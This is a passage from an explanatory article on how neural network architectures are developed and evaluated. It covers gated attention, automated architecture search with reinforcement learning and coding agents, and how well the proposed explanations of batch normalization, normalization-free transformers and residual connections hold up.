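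Qiu and colleagues also tested the gate in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. They narrowed the feedforward blocks to keep the total size equal, and mostly used hyperparameters tuned for the baseline, which makes the gate's advantage more convincing. The gate lowered loss by 0.008 in a 28-layer model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, and by 0.036 in a 48-layer model trained on 1 trillion. At a higher learning rate, the 48-layer model failed to train without the gate but trained well with it.

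They offer two reasons for the improvement. One is that a gate between the value and output matrices adds a nonlinear step. Without it, the two matrices act as a single matrix of limited rank, which is why researchers could multiply them to analyze induction heads. A gate after the output matrix leaves the two acting as one, and it hardly helped.

The other reason is that the best gates were mostly closed, averaging 0.116. When the researchers kept the gate between 0.5 and 1, perplexity rose from 5.761 to 5.900. They suggest that a closed gate lets a head ignore irrelevant text. Ordinary attention shares must add up to 1, and heads often put much of the total on the first token regardless of its content. The gate reduced the first token's share from 46.7% to 4.8%.

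These tests connect the gain to two properties of the gate more closely than Shazeer's table did for feedforward blocks. They still don't show how the properties improve training, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge having no rigorous theory of how the first token's share of attention affects performance on longer texts.

Later results are mixed. Zhao and colleagues tested a gate together with normalized queries and keys and found a gain of 0.3 points, which was within the noise of their experiments and smaller than the gain from normalization alone. But they trained their models on only 23 billion tokens, so a benefit that depends on long training might not have appeared. Reflection's researchers adopted the gate for Beam, mainly because it suppressed the extremely large activations they had seen after the attention block. Their gates start almost closed, at about 0.08.

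### How much the architecture matters

A new architecture often comes with more data, more compute and a better training recipe, which can make the architecture look more important than it is. The best-known case is the comparison between vision transformers and convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. In 2022, Zhuang Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, with a recipe like those used for vision transformers, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.1% to 78.8%.

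A year later, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images, with compute budgets similar to those of large vision transformers. Their best network reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning, about as good as the transformers. They compared it with published transformer results instead of training transformers themselves, so the data and training methods matched only approximately. But the result makes it unlikely that the transformer's architecture alone explained its lead in large-scale image recognition.

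The choice of architecture still matters. Researchers had spent years improving both kinds of network, and the comparison doesn't include the many designs they had abandoned. The result also depends on the task. When Narang and colleagues replaced attention with a form of convolution in their language model, the final loss rose from 1.838 to 2.047, and the translation score fell from 26.6 to 17.0.

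*Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the technical report on an open language model, makes a closer comparison for text. It fits separate scaling laws to a transformer, a linear recurrent network, which carries a summary forward from token to token, and a hybrid of the two. Each law has the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The exponents α and β were statistically indistinguishable across the three designs. If they are truly equal, a better architecture lowers the whole curve without making it steeper, like a fixed discount on compute. Small differences could still matter, however. If loss fell as compute to the power −0.052 instead of −0.050, the steeper design would gain an extra 32% in compute each time budgets grew a thousandfold.

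Leading models also use different kinds of attention. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 11 of the best open-weight models in September 2026. Some let every token attend to all earlier ones, some restrict attention to selected blocks of text, and others add recurrent layers. All of them have some way to look up individual earlier tokens. No single version of attention seems necessary for a strong model. The list doesn't show that the designs are equally good, because their developers used different data and amounts of compute.

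### Where the proposals come from

Researchers who develop architectures by trial and error usually have a reason for trying a change, even if they can't be sure it will work. Some automated searches, however, come close to changing designs at random and keeping whatever scores best.

Some proposals follow from a calculation. If the outputs that Beam's blocks add to the residual stream are unrelated, the sum of n outputs grows as √n, just as the sum of random products in a neuron does. Reflection's researchers therefore divide the sum by √n, which keeps the stream at about the same size throughout the network. They can calculate what the change will do to the activations, but they still need a design comparison to find out whether it improves the model.

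Researchers try other changes because of hardware limits. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. Beam's 48 query heads share eight key-value heads, which makes this store six times smaller. Researchers may accept such a change even if it slightly raises the loss, because the finished model is cheaper to run.

Researchers also rely on intuition. Beam uses adjustable numbers to spread tokens evenly over its experts. Reflection's researchers suspected that changing these numbers at a constant rate would be harmful late in training, so they let the rate fall to zero and found that this made training more stable.

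New architectures usually reuse most of an existing design. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined the code of 48 language-model architectures that joined a widely used software library in 2025. In 39 of them, at least two of the three core blocks came from another model, most often Llama. This is partly because the library's policy is to write new models as edits of old ones. Copying is sensible when each alternative requires a training run, but a feature can then become common without many teams having tested it.

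Published evidence for the new parts is often weak. Türkoğlu also sampled 40 technical reports and found 73 claims of a new architecture or training method. Only 19 came with a comparison that changed nothing else, and 34 came with no comparison. These counts are approximate, because language models classified the claims and the two main ones agreed only moderately well on how thoroughly a claim had been tested. Developers may also have run comparisons that they didn't publish. Only four of the 40 reports mentioned more than one training run, so readers of the others can't judge how much of a reported gain was luck.

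## Automated architecture search

An automated search also works by trial and error, but a program chooses each change. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide a search into three parts:

- *Search space:* the set of designs the program may consider.
- *Search method:* the rule that picks the next design.
- *Evaluation method:* the test of a design's quality, usually a cheap estimate of how well it would do after full training.

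People choose all three.

### Reinforcement learning on 800 GPUs

Modern architecture search began at Google with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), which searched over convolutional image networks. For each layer, the program picked a filter height and a filter width, each from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. That gives 64 options per layer and about 10^27 designs with 15 layers, not counting the extra connections the program could add between layers.

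A small network called the controller made these choices one after another, giving each option a probability. A computer then trained the design for 50 passes through the data and measured its accuracy on 5,000 held-out images. The reward R was that accuracy cubed. The controller's weights then moved by a step proportional to

(R − b) × gradient of log P(design)

where P is the probability the controller had given to the design, and b is a running average of earlier results. Suppose b is 0.80. A design with 95% accuracy earns 0.95³ = 0.86, so the controller becomes more likely to make the same choices again. A design with 90% accuracy earns 0.73, and its choices become less likely.

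After trying 12,800 designs, Zoph and Le took the one with the best validation accuracy, tuned its training settings and trained it fully. Their best model misclassified 3.65% of the CIFAR-10 test images. They reported this as 0.09 percentage points better than the previous best model of a similar kind, or nine of the 10,000 test images. One network designed by people had a lower error in the same comparison, 3.46%. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), the search used 800 GPUs for two weeks and revived the field.

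### Random search does almost as well

Later methods needed much less computation. Many used weight sharing, in which all designs draw on one set of weights, so the program doesn't have to train each design from scratch. But few researchers had checked whether their search methods beat a good random search.

Li and Talwalkar tested random search as a baseline. Their program drew designs at random, trained many of them briefly and continued only with the promising ones. On CIFAR-10, its best design had an error of 2.85%, compared with the 2.89% published for ENAS, a leading method that used reinforcement learning. On a standard language task, it reached a perplexity of 56.4, compared with 56.3 for ENAS. DARTS, which searches by gradient steps, still did better than this baseline. But when Li and Talwalkar added weight sharing to random search, it beat all earlier designs found by automated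 search on the language task and came close to DARTS on CIFAR-10.

Random search can perform this well if most designs in the search space are good. In these experiments, people had already chosen the possible operations and how to stack copies of a small block into a full network, so the program designed only the block. Among 60 random designs, there is a 95% chance that at least one is in the best 5% of the search space (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). If the designs in that top group are almost equally good, a cleverer search method can improve the result only slightly.

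The training recipe also helps every design in the space. Zoph and Le copied DenseNet's, the network with the 3.46% error. Li and Talwalkar didn't measure how much the recipe contributed, but a newer recipe alone had raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 2.7 points.

"Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search" (2019) examined 12 search papers from leading conferences and found that none could be reproduced exactly. All the papers that came with code left out the random seeds. Most reported only the best design, apparently from a single search, so luck may explain part of the gains.

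### The estimate steers the search

A search program finds designs that do well on a quick estimate, but these may not do best after full training. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) describes a search that started from several image networks, including one with attention, and scored each new design after one pass through the data. Attention learns slowly, and the best-scoring design had dropped all of it. The paper presents this as a sign that the search wasn't bound by the belief that attention is better. But attention might have helped with longer training, which the search couldn't test by scoring designs after one pass.

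Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) used the same kind of estimate in *From Memorization to Creativity*. They repeatedly trained a language model on its own best designs for image networks. Over 18 rounds, the average accuracy of new designs after one pass through CIFAR-10 rose from 28% to 51%. They don't claim that any of these designs, when fully trained, would beat one made by people.

### One round of an evolutionary search

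Cooper, Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Architectural Complexity of Neural Networks* that older searches mostly rearrange known operations. A language model can write a new design as code, so nobody has to list the options in advance. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such a system, ASI-ARCH, and used it to improve linear attention in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*.

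Linear attention replaces the stored keys and values of earlier tokens with a fixed-size summary, usually a matrix that returns a value when multiplied by a key. The starting design, DeltaNet, updates this matrix by correcting its errors. If the matrix returns 3 for a key whose value should be 5, DeltaNet adds at most 2. A simpler design would add 5, so the matrix would return 8.

ASI-ARCH is an evolutionary search: it makes new designs by changing successful ones. Each round has six steps:

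1. The program picks a parent from the ten best designs so far, and four more examples from places 11 to 50.
2. A language model reads these, along with earlier results and notes on about 100 research papers. It writes the code for a new design and a reason for the change.
3. Automatic checks reject designs that contain errors or closely resemble earlier ones.
4. A computer trains a version with 20 million parameters on a billion tokens and gives it up to 500 questions from each test.
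5. The program calculates a fitness score.
6. A language model writes an analysis of the result for later rounds. After every 50 new designs, the program updates its list of the best 50.

The fitness score is

fitness = ⅓ × (loss score + test score + judge's score)

Each of the three parts of the fitness score lies between 0 and 1. The first two measure improvement over DeltaNet, and the third is a language model's rating of the design's novelty, efficiency and elegance. Parts of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would give a fitness of 0.7. The formula compresses large improvements, so the language model's rating had more influence late in the search, as Xu and colleagues intended.

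### What 1,773 trials produced

| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 tried, 1,350 passed |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 tried, 105 passed |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 tried |

The project took about 20,000 GPU hours. Xu and colleagues call the 105 designs state of the art, meaning they beat the baselines in the team's own comparison at 340 million parameters. In the final test, the best design averaged 52.01% on 14 sets of questions, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a strong human-made design. By these figures, the best design's gain over DeltaNet was nearly three times Mamba2's.

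This ratio means little because Mamba2's gain is so small. One of the 14 sets has only 120 questions, and six more correct answers there would raise the average by 0.36 points, which is more than Mamba2's gain. The paper also gives no error estimates for these scores. The improvement in predicting text is more convincing, since all five designs had lower perplexity on Wikipedia (15.8 to 16.7) than DeltaNet (17.0).

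However, the new designs processed 18–32% fewer tokens per second in training than DeltaNet and used 42–99% more memory. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so DeltaNet could have trained on 21–48% more text in the time the new designs took.

The gains also shrank as the models got larger. At 20 million parameters, the design that later won the final test had a loss 0.145 below that of Gated DeltaNet, an improved version of DeltaNet. At 340 million, its lead was 0.072. The lead shrank for all but one of the designs in the gallery, often by more than half. In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize academic research on architectures for often relying on comparisons at a single small size.

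The first version of the paper, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, announced the "first demonstration of Artificial Superintelligence for AI research". The abstract of the revised version drops this claim. The amount of training data is also unclear, because *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same average scores for DeltaNet and the best new designs but says they were trained on 100 billion tokens instead of 15 billion.

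### Five-minute experiments

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), which evolves computer code in a similar loop, made training faster without changing the network's design. The company reports that it found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which made the operation 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

In 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which leaves the whole search to one coding agent. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a training script of about 630 lines that the agent edits unattended over hundreds of experiments. The rules in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) allow the agent to change the architecture, the optimizer or any other part of the script, but not the data or the test. Each run lasts five minutes. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode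 each byte of new text, so lower is better.

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, report that Karpathy's agent reached about 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials. They then gave several methods the same task, with 24 hours of GPU time and three seeds each. Some methods could change only 14 settings, such as depth and learning rates, while others could edit the code:

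| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Starting settings | 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, a language model, choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search over the 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical method that favours settings like those of the best trials | 0.9768 |
| A classical method with Opus 4.6 making 30% of the proposals | 0.9739 |

Editing the code and TPE are effectively tied. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that editing the code still falls short, but the gap of 0.0002 is only about a tenth of the usual variation between runs. The strongest coding agents of late 2026 are newer than both and might do better.

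Random search did much worse here than in Li and Talwalkar's experiments. The model ran out of memory in 56% of random search's trials, compared with 11% of TPE's. This fits the explanation for random search's earlier success, since this search space still contained unusable designs.

The five-minute limit also affects which changes look good. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports seven improvements that a team of agents found on this task. The agents labelled each one as fitting more training steps into five minutes, adding parameters or improving the optimizer. Fitting more steps into five minutes lowers the score even if the design learns no more from each token.

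### Sixteen agents and 63 designs

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a search by 16 agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had a profile from a different field, such as dynamical systems or adaptive filtering, and kept private notes. The program gave more turns to agents whose recent designs had improved on the team's best, but still gave the others a chance. In 80 rounds, the team trained 63 designs, each with 150 million parameters.

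The best architecture was Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN). It extends Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a newer relative of DeltaNet, by adding a vector alongside the matrix memory. Unlike the matrix, the vector contributes the same information for every query. CFDN corrects the vector first, and the matrix then learns from the remaining error. For example, if the right value is 5 and the vector supplies 1 and the matrix 2, the error is 2. If correcting the vector removes half of that error, the matrix learns from the remaining 1.

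| Measure | GDN2, 150M | CFDN, 150M | GDN2, 1.3B | CFDN, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense questions (%) | 43.6 | 43.3 | 52.7 | 54.5 |
| Finding facts hidden in a text (%) | 25.8 | 29.8 | 66.9 | 67.3 |

This comparison is fairer than ASI-ARCH's because Liu and colleagues gave fewer training tokens to designs that needed more compute per token, so that all used the same total compute. CFDN had a lower perplexity at both sizes, but its lead in finding hidden facts nearly disappeared at the larger size. Its lead on common-sense questions is partly due to GDN2's weak score, and CFDN beat the best older design by only 0.6 points. These are the team's own results, with one score per design and no estimate of noise.

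Liu and colleagues also ran the search once without the profiles, once without the private notes and once with equal turns for all agents. The best designs from these searches scored 0.54, 0.56 and 0.76 on the team's combined measure, compared with 1.04 for the full system. They conclude that all three features help, but they report only one search for each arrangement, and the best score among about 65 designs depends partly on luck.

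### Did anyone test the agents' reasons?

A search produces a record of its trials as well as a design. Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 5,000 mentions of components in the reasons ASI-ARCH gave for its 1,773 designs. The 105 best designs relied more on familiar components, especially gates and convolutions, and rarely used exotic ones such as physics-inspired mechanisms. In another count, about half of all design ideas came from the human research papers and only 10% were the model's own. Among the best designs, 6.6% of the ideas were original.

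This shows what tended to work in ASI-ARCH, but not why. Gates may suit linear attention, or the language model may write better code for parts it has seen many times. A design that learns slowly at first would also have failed the short first test.

ASI-ARCH didn't test the reasons it gave for individual designs. It compared each design with its parent and similar designs, and inferred from the differences what each part contributed. Xu and colleagues say this approximates a controlled comparison without extra training runs. But if one design adds a gate and a convolution, and another adds the same gate and a new kind of memory, their scores don't show the effect of the gate alone. To measure that, someone would have to train a network with only the gate added.

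Xu and colleagues tested whether the system's findings carried over to other designs. The system turned them into general rules, mostly about gating and routing, and applied these to three other kinds of network with 340 million parameters. Average scores rose by 0.35 points for Mamba2, 0.14 for HGRN2 and 2.05 for GLA. The gain for GLA is large enough to suggest that some of the rules are useful beyond DeltaNet. But the rules describe what to add to a network, and their success doesn't show that the reasons behind them are right.

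In the later search, each agent had to state why its change should help and which result would count against it. The design just before CFDN corrected the matrix first and the vector second, which lowered perplexity but hurt common-sense and retrieval scores. Given this result, another agent reconsidered which memory to correct first, and reversing the order produced the team's best design. The order of the updates therefore seems to matter, but the scores don't show whether the vector stores shared context, as the agents claim.

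*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) examined a simpler task, in which a language model seemed to quickly find good settings for models trained on tables of data. Most of the benefit came from the default settings the researchers had given it at the start, though it would be easy to credit the language model's search. Its own proposals brought no measurable improvement on new data, and a classical search that started from the same defaults soon overtook it.

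## Explanations offered after a design worked

Once a design has worked, it is easy to think of many explanations that fit the result. An explanation is more credible if it correctly predicts the result of a change that nobody has tried. If a component helps because it has a certain effect, a network that keeps the component but loses the effect should do worse, and one that gets the effect in some other way should do better. Researchers have run both kinds of test on normalization, which rescales activations, and similar tests on residual connections, which add a block's input to its output.

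### Batch normalization

Batch normalization rescales each neuron's values over the mini-batch of examples behind one training step. For each value x, it computes

x̂ = (x − μ)/σ, then y = γx̂ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's values in the batch, and γ and β are learned.

Suppose a neuron's values for four images are 2, 4, 4 and 10. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 3, so the normalized values are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. With γ = 2 and β = 1, the layer passes on −1, 0.33, 0.33 and 4.33. With γ = 3 and β = 5, it passes on the original values, so the network can learn to undo the normalization. After training, the layer uses fixed averages instead of the batch's mean and standard deviation, so the answer for one image doesn't depend on the others.

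Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) reported that an image classifier with batch normalization reached the same accuracy as one without it in a fourteenth of the training steps. They attributed the gain to reducing what they called internal covariate shift. As the weights of earlier layers change during training, the distribution of each layer's inputs changes too, and the layer has to keep adjusting. Batch normalization fixes the mean and variance, which should make those inputs steadier. They also listed other benefits, such as higher learning rates and gradients that depend less on the size of the weights.

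The faster training shows that batch normalization works, but any of these benefits could be the cause.

### Putting the shift back

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalization helps by keeping each layer's inputs stable. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 and added random noise after each normalization layer, changing the mean and spread of the noise at every step. If stable inputs explained the gain, most of it should have disappeared. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than one without any, although its inputs were the least stable of the three.

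The same noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all, so a weaker version of the original explanation could still be true. Batch normalization may protect a network from unstable inputs without making them stable, because when noise shifts the inputs for the whole batch, the next normalization layer can subtract part of that shift.

Santurkar and colleagues also measured the shift by comparing a layer's gradient before and after updating all earlier layers. If batch normalization reduced the layer's need to readjust to those updates, it should have made the two gradients more alike. In a 25-layer network without nonlinear functions, the gradients were nearly identical without batch normalization and almost unrelated with it, yet the normalized network trained much better.

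The original explanation remains common in teaching. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes later layers as chasing a moving target, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents internal covariate shift as the problem that batch normalization solves.

### The smoother-loss account

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. If the gradient changes little over a step, it still indicates how to reduce the loss, so training can use longer steps. In their image network, batch normalization reduced the change in the gradient along the step direction by a factor of up to nearly 100.

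The four-image example shows part of the reason. Suppose the loss has slopes of 1, 2, 0 and 1 with respect to the layer's four outputs, and γ is 3. Normalization cancels the average slope of 1, because it would push all four of the neuron's values by the same amount. The slopes that reach the neuron are 0, 1, −1 and 0, and the sum of their squares is 2 instead of 6. Santurkar and colleagues proved a general version of this for a single layer.

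Unlike the older account, theirs implied that other ways of rescaling activations should help if they smooth the loss, even if they make the inputs less stable. The researchers replaced the standard deviation with other measures of size, such as one based on absolute values. The inputs then shifted more than in an unnormalized network, but the networks trained about as well as with batch normalization.

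Later measurements weakened this account too. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) measured the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes, in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Without batch normalization, networks with 32 and 38 layers ended up in more sharply curved regions, as the account predicts, but a 20-layer network ended up in a flatter one. Yao and colleagues point out that a proof about one layer leaves out how the layers interact.

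A more basic problem is that the learning rate affects the curvature. Take a loss of ½λw² for a single weight w, where λ is the curvature. A gradient step with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηλ)w. If η is 0.1 and λ is 15, w becomes −0.5w, which is closer to the minimum at 0. If λ is 25, w becomes −1.5w, and each step overshoots further. The steps converge only if λ is below 2/η, which is 20 here.

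*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found that the largest curvature rises to about 2/η during training, where η is the learning rate, and then stays there, with or without batch normalization. Santurkar and colleagues' measurements fit this, since at a learning rate of 0.1 their curvature measure was about 20 for both networks. In their 25-layer linear network, batch normalization made the loss look much smoother when they measured the gradient's change over 30 times the length of a training step, but the difference disappeared over the length of an actual step.

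These experiments mostly used small networks and computed each gradient from all the training data. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes a similar limit for training in mini-batches, but that limit applies to the curvature within a batch. The small network with batch normalization still trained faster than the one without it at every learning rate tested, so smoothness along the training path can't be the whole reason for its speed. Smoothness farther from the path might explain why batch normalization allows higher learning rates.

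*An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) compared two networks that differed only in how they calculated batch statistics. One trained far faster than the other, even though their largest curvature was almost the same.

Santurkar and colleagues' mathematical claim that batch normalization brings the starting weights closer to a good solution was also wrong. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, found a counterexample with a single neuron, two weights and three training examples. They start the neuron at the best weights for the unnormalized network, (1, 3). The claim implies that these weights must also be optimal with batch normalization, but the gradient there is (−0.34, 0.11) instead of zero. The counterexample disproves the general claim, but it doesn't show that batch normalization never improves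 the starting weights, although the paper's title suggests this.

Doubling all the weights into a normalized neuron doesn't change its output, because the standard deviation it is divided by doubles too. The weights therefore matter only through their direction, and a separate parameter, γ, sets the strength of the output. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that learning direction and strength separately speeds up training. In support, it notes that weight normalization, which also separates them but doesn't use batch statistics, brings similar gains.

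### Transformers without normalization

Transformers usually use layer normalization, which applies the same formula to one token's numbers at a time, so the other examples in the batch have no influence. Many language models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. Researchers widely considered a normalization layer essential for training deep networks, and those who replaced attention nearly always kept the normalization.

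In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined normalization layers in trained image and speech models. For any one token, the layer's output is a straight-line function of its input. But tokens with extreme values have large standard deviations, so the layer shrinks them more. In the deeper layers, plotting outputs against inputs for all tokens gives an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the values lie on its nearly straight middle part, and the layer squashes the rest.

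The researchers replaced each normalization layer with a function of this shape, which they called Dynamic Tanh, or DyT:

DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

In DyT, α is one learned number per layer. With α = 0.5, γ = 1 and β = 0, an input of 1 becomes 0.46, while 10 and 100 both become almost exactly 1. DyT calculates no mean or standard deviation, yet it matched normalization in most of the paper's tests, including Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens.

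ViT-B, a vision transformer, reached 82.5% accuracy on ImageNet with the full DyT function and 81.1% without α. Without tanh, training collapsed after reaching 61.0%. Replacing tanh with a straight line cut off at fixed limits gave 82.2%, so limiting extreme values seems to matter more than the exact curve. During training, α also stayed close to 1 divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, so the network learned a scale similar to the one normalization would have calculated.

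These results count against the idea that transformers need measured statistics to keep each layer's inputs steady. The remaining explanations involve keeping activations in a suitable range and limiting extreme values. *SCALAR* (2025) likewise suggests that the squashing may be the main benefit. However, Zhu and colleagues had trouble using DyT in place of batch normalization in preliminary tests on ResNets. With DyT, the Llama models also needed an extra learned scale after the embedding and carefully chosen starting values for α.

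### Searching for a better curve

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, asked which properties such a function needs. They changed one property at a time in ViT-B:

- *Centred on zero:* Moving the curve up or down by 0.5 lowered accuracy slightly, and moving it by 2 stopped training.
- *Bounded:* A straight line failed, but reached 82.2% when cut off at −1 and 1. Some functions without limits also worked if they grew slowly enough.
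- *Responsive near zero:* A curve that was flat between −3 and 3 failed.
- *Always rising or always falling:* A sine wave scored 81.6%, a point below the best rising curve. Turning that curve upside down cost only 0.1 points.

They then compared 16 functions that met all four conditions. The winner was erf, an S-shaped curve related to the bell curve, which they used in the form

Derf(x) = γ erf(αx + s) + β

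where s is another learned number. The table combines results from both papers. FID compares generated images with real ones, and lower values are better.

| Model and measure | Normalization | DyT | Derf |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet accuracy | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| ViT-L, ImageNet accuracy | 83.1% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| DiT-XL, image generation, FID | 19.94 | 20.83 | 18.92 |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters), validation loss | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
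| Llama 7B, training loss | 1.59 | 1.60 | not tested |
| Llama 70B, training loss | 1.45 | 1.45 | not tested |

Derf was picked as the best of 16 functions, so its lead in the search could partly be due to luck. But it also beat normalization on speech and DNA data, which the search hadn't used. It only matched normalization on the one language model tested, which was small.

The four properties helped rule out functions that fail, but didn't predict which function would work best. The 16 candidates ranged from 81.4% to 82.8% on ViT-B. Tanh still did worse than erf in image generation after being stretched to match it as closely as possible.

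A replacement for normalization does not always work better the more it resembles normalization. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derived DyT from RMSNorm and showed that a related function, based on x/√(1 + x²), treats extreme values more like normalization than tanh does. But in Chen and colleagues' search, this function scored 82.3% against 82.6% for tanh, and it was also worse at image generation.

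Training loss was still lower with normalization than with Derf in all ten models that Chen and colleagues compared. They suggest that Derf overfits less because its fixed curve can't adapt as freely to the activations. That would fit the gains on images and the tie on GPT-2, since language models usually train on most of their text only a few times and have less opportunity to overfit. But Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately.

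### Residual connections

A residual block computes x + F(x), where x is its input and F is the function its layers compute. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), by Kaiming He and colleagues, introduced the design to solve the "degradation problem". They trained ordinary image networks with 18 and 34 layers. The deeper one had a higher error even on its training images, so overfitting wasn't the cause. Some of its layers could have matched the 18-layer network while the rest passed their input on unchanged, but training didn't find that solution. With residual connections, which added no parameters in this comparison, the 34-layer network beat the 18-layer one by 2.8 percentage points.

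Kaiming He and colleagues argued, according to *Primal-dual residual networks* (2018), that a residual block needs only zero weights to pass on its input. If so, extra blocks should do little harm. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) tested simplified networks with 32 and 44 layers. Going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by 3.5 in the ordinary network and by 1.5 in the residual one, so the residual connections reduced the harm from added depth but didn't remove it. The comparison exaggerates their benefit, because the ordinary 44-layer network could train only at a tenth of the others' learning rate and was given no extra training time to compensate.

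A more common explanation is that the connections keep gradients from vanishing. Vanishing gradients can make deep networks fail, but they don't explain the degradation problem. If each of 34 layers multiplied the gradient by 0.8, only 0.05% of it would reach the first layer. A residual block instead multiplies it by 1 plus the slope of F, which stays near 1 if F is small. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) attributes the degradation problem to vanishing or exploding gradients. If that were right, any other method of preserving the signal should also solve the problem. But He and colleagues' ordinary networks already used batch normalization, which kept the forward signal from dying out, and they still degraded. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) adds that very deep networks do worse even when designers preserve signals in both directions.

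A residual network can also be seen as a collection of shallower ones. The signal can pass through each block or go around it, so a 34-layer ResNet with 16 blocks has 2^16 = 65,536 paths, and a typical path goes through only eight blocks. If so, deleting a block from a trained network should do little harm, because half the paths remain. Andreas Veit and colleagues found this in 2016, whereas deleting a layer from an ordinary network ruined it. But this result concerns the finished network, so it doesn't show that having many paths makes training easier. A network whose blocks each make a small correction would also survive the deletion.

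The smoother-loss account predicts that removing the residual connections will make the loss more sharply curved. Early support came from plots of the loss along two random directions, which are very little evidence about a network with millions of weights. Yao and colleagues measured the curvature directly and found that removing the connections generally increased it, but only slightly, in both shallower and deeper networks. If curvature caused the degradation problem, the increase should have been larger in the deeper networks.

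### Several reasons at once

These accounts can be true together, and a component's main benefit may depend on the rest of the design. According to work summarised in *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020), batch normalization makes most blocks in a ResNet contribute little at the start of training, so the signal mainly follows short paths. If so, a ResNet should be able to do without batch normalization when its blocks start out weak for some other reason. In 2021, Andrew Brock and colleagues trained ResNets that performed well without it, though they used controls on the weights and gradients as well as suitable starting values.

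The same idea didn't carry over to vision transformers. Zhu and colleagues tried two methods, Fixup and SkipInit, that rely on starting values alone. With tuned learning rates, ViT-B reached only 77.2% accuracy with Fixup and 74.1% with SkipInit, compared with 82.3% with layer normalization and 82.8% with DyT. Good starting values may provide much of the benefit of batch normalization in a ResNet, but a transformer seems to need control over its activations throughout training.

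Normalization can also have benefits that nobody had in mind. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports that functions with mostly positive outputs make weights drift towards negative values during training. Subtracting the mean suppresses this drift. By this account, weights should drift in models that use RMSNorm, which leaves the mean in place. The Llama models use RMSNorm and train well, so suppressing the drift can't be essential, even if it helps elsewhere.

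## What theory can predict about an architecture

Researchers adopted normalization and residual connections first and explained them later. In a few areas, though, a designer can calculate some properties of a network before training it. These calculations are most reliable for a network that hasn't started training, because its weights are then random numbers with a known spread. They get less reliable the more they depend on what the network learns.

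### Keeping the signal's size through 50 layers

Starting weights of size about 1/√n keep a neuron's sum near 1 if its n inputs are near 1. ReLU changes this by a small factor, which compounds in a deep network. Suppose the weights are independent random numbers with a mean of zero and a variance of v. The products have random signs, so the mean square of their sum y is

mean of y² = n × v × mean of x²

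The inputs x come from ReLU neurons in the layer before. With random weights, the sums in that layer are negative as often as positive, so ReLU sets half of them to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, which halves their mean square. Each layer therefore multiplies the signal's mean square by nv/2:

- With v = 1/n, the factor is 1/2, and after 50 layers about 10^−15 of the mean square is left.
- With v = 2/n, the factor is 1, and the signal keeps its size at any depth.
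- With v = 3/n, the factor is 1.5, and after 50 layers the mean square is about 600 million times too large.

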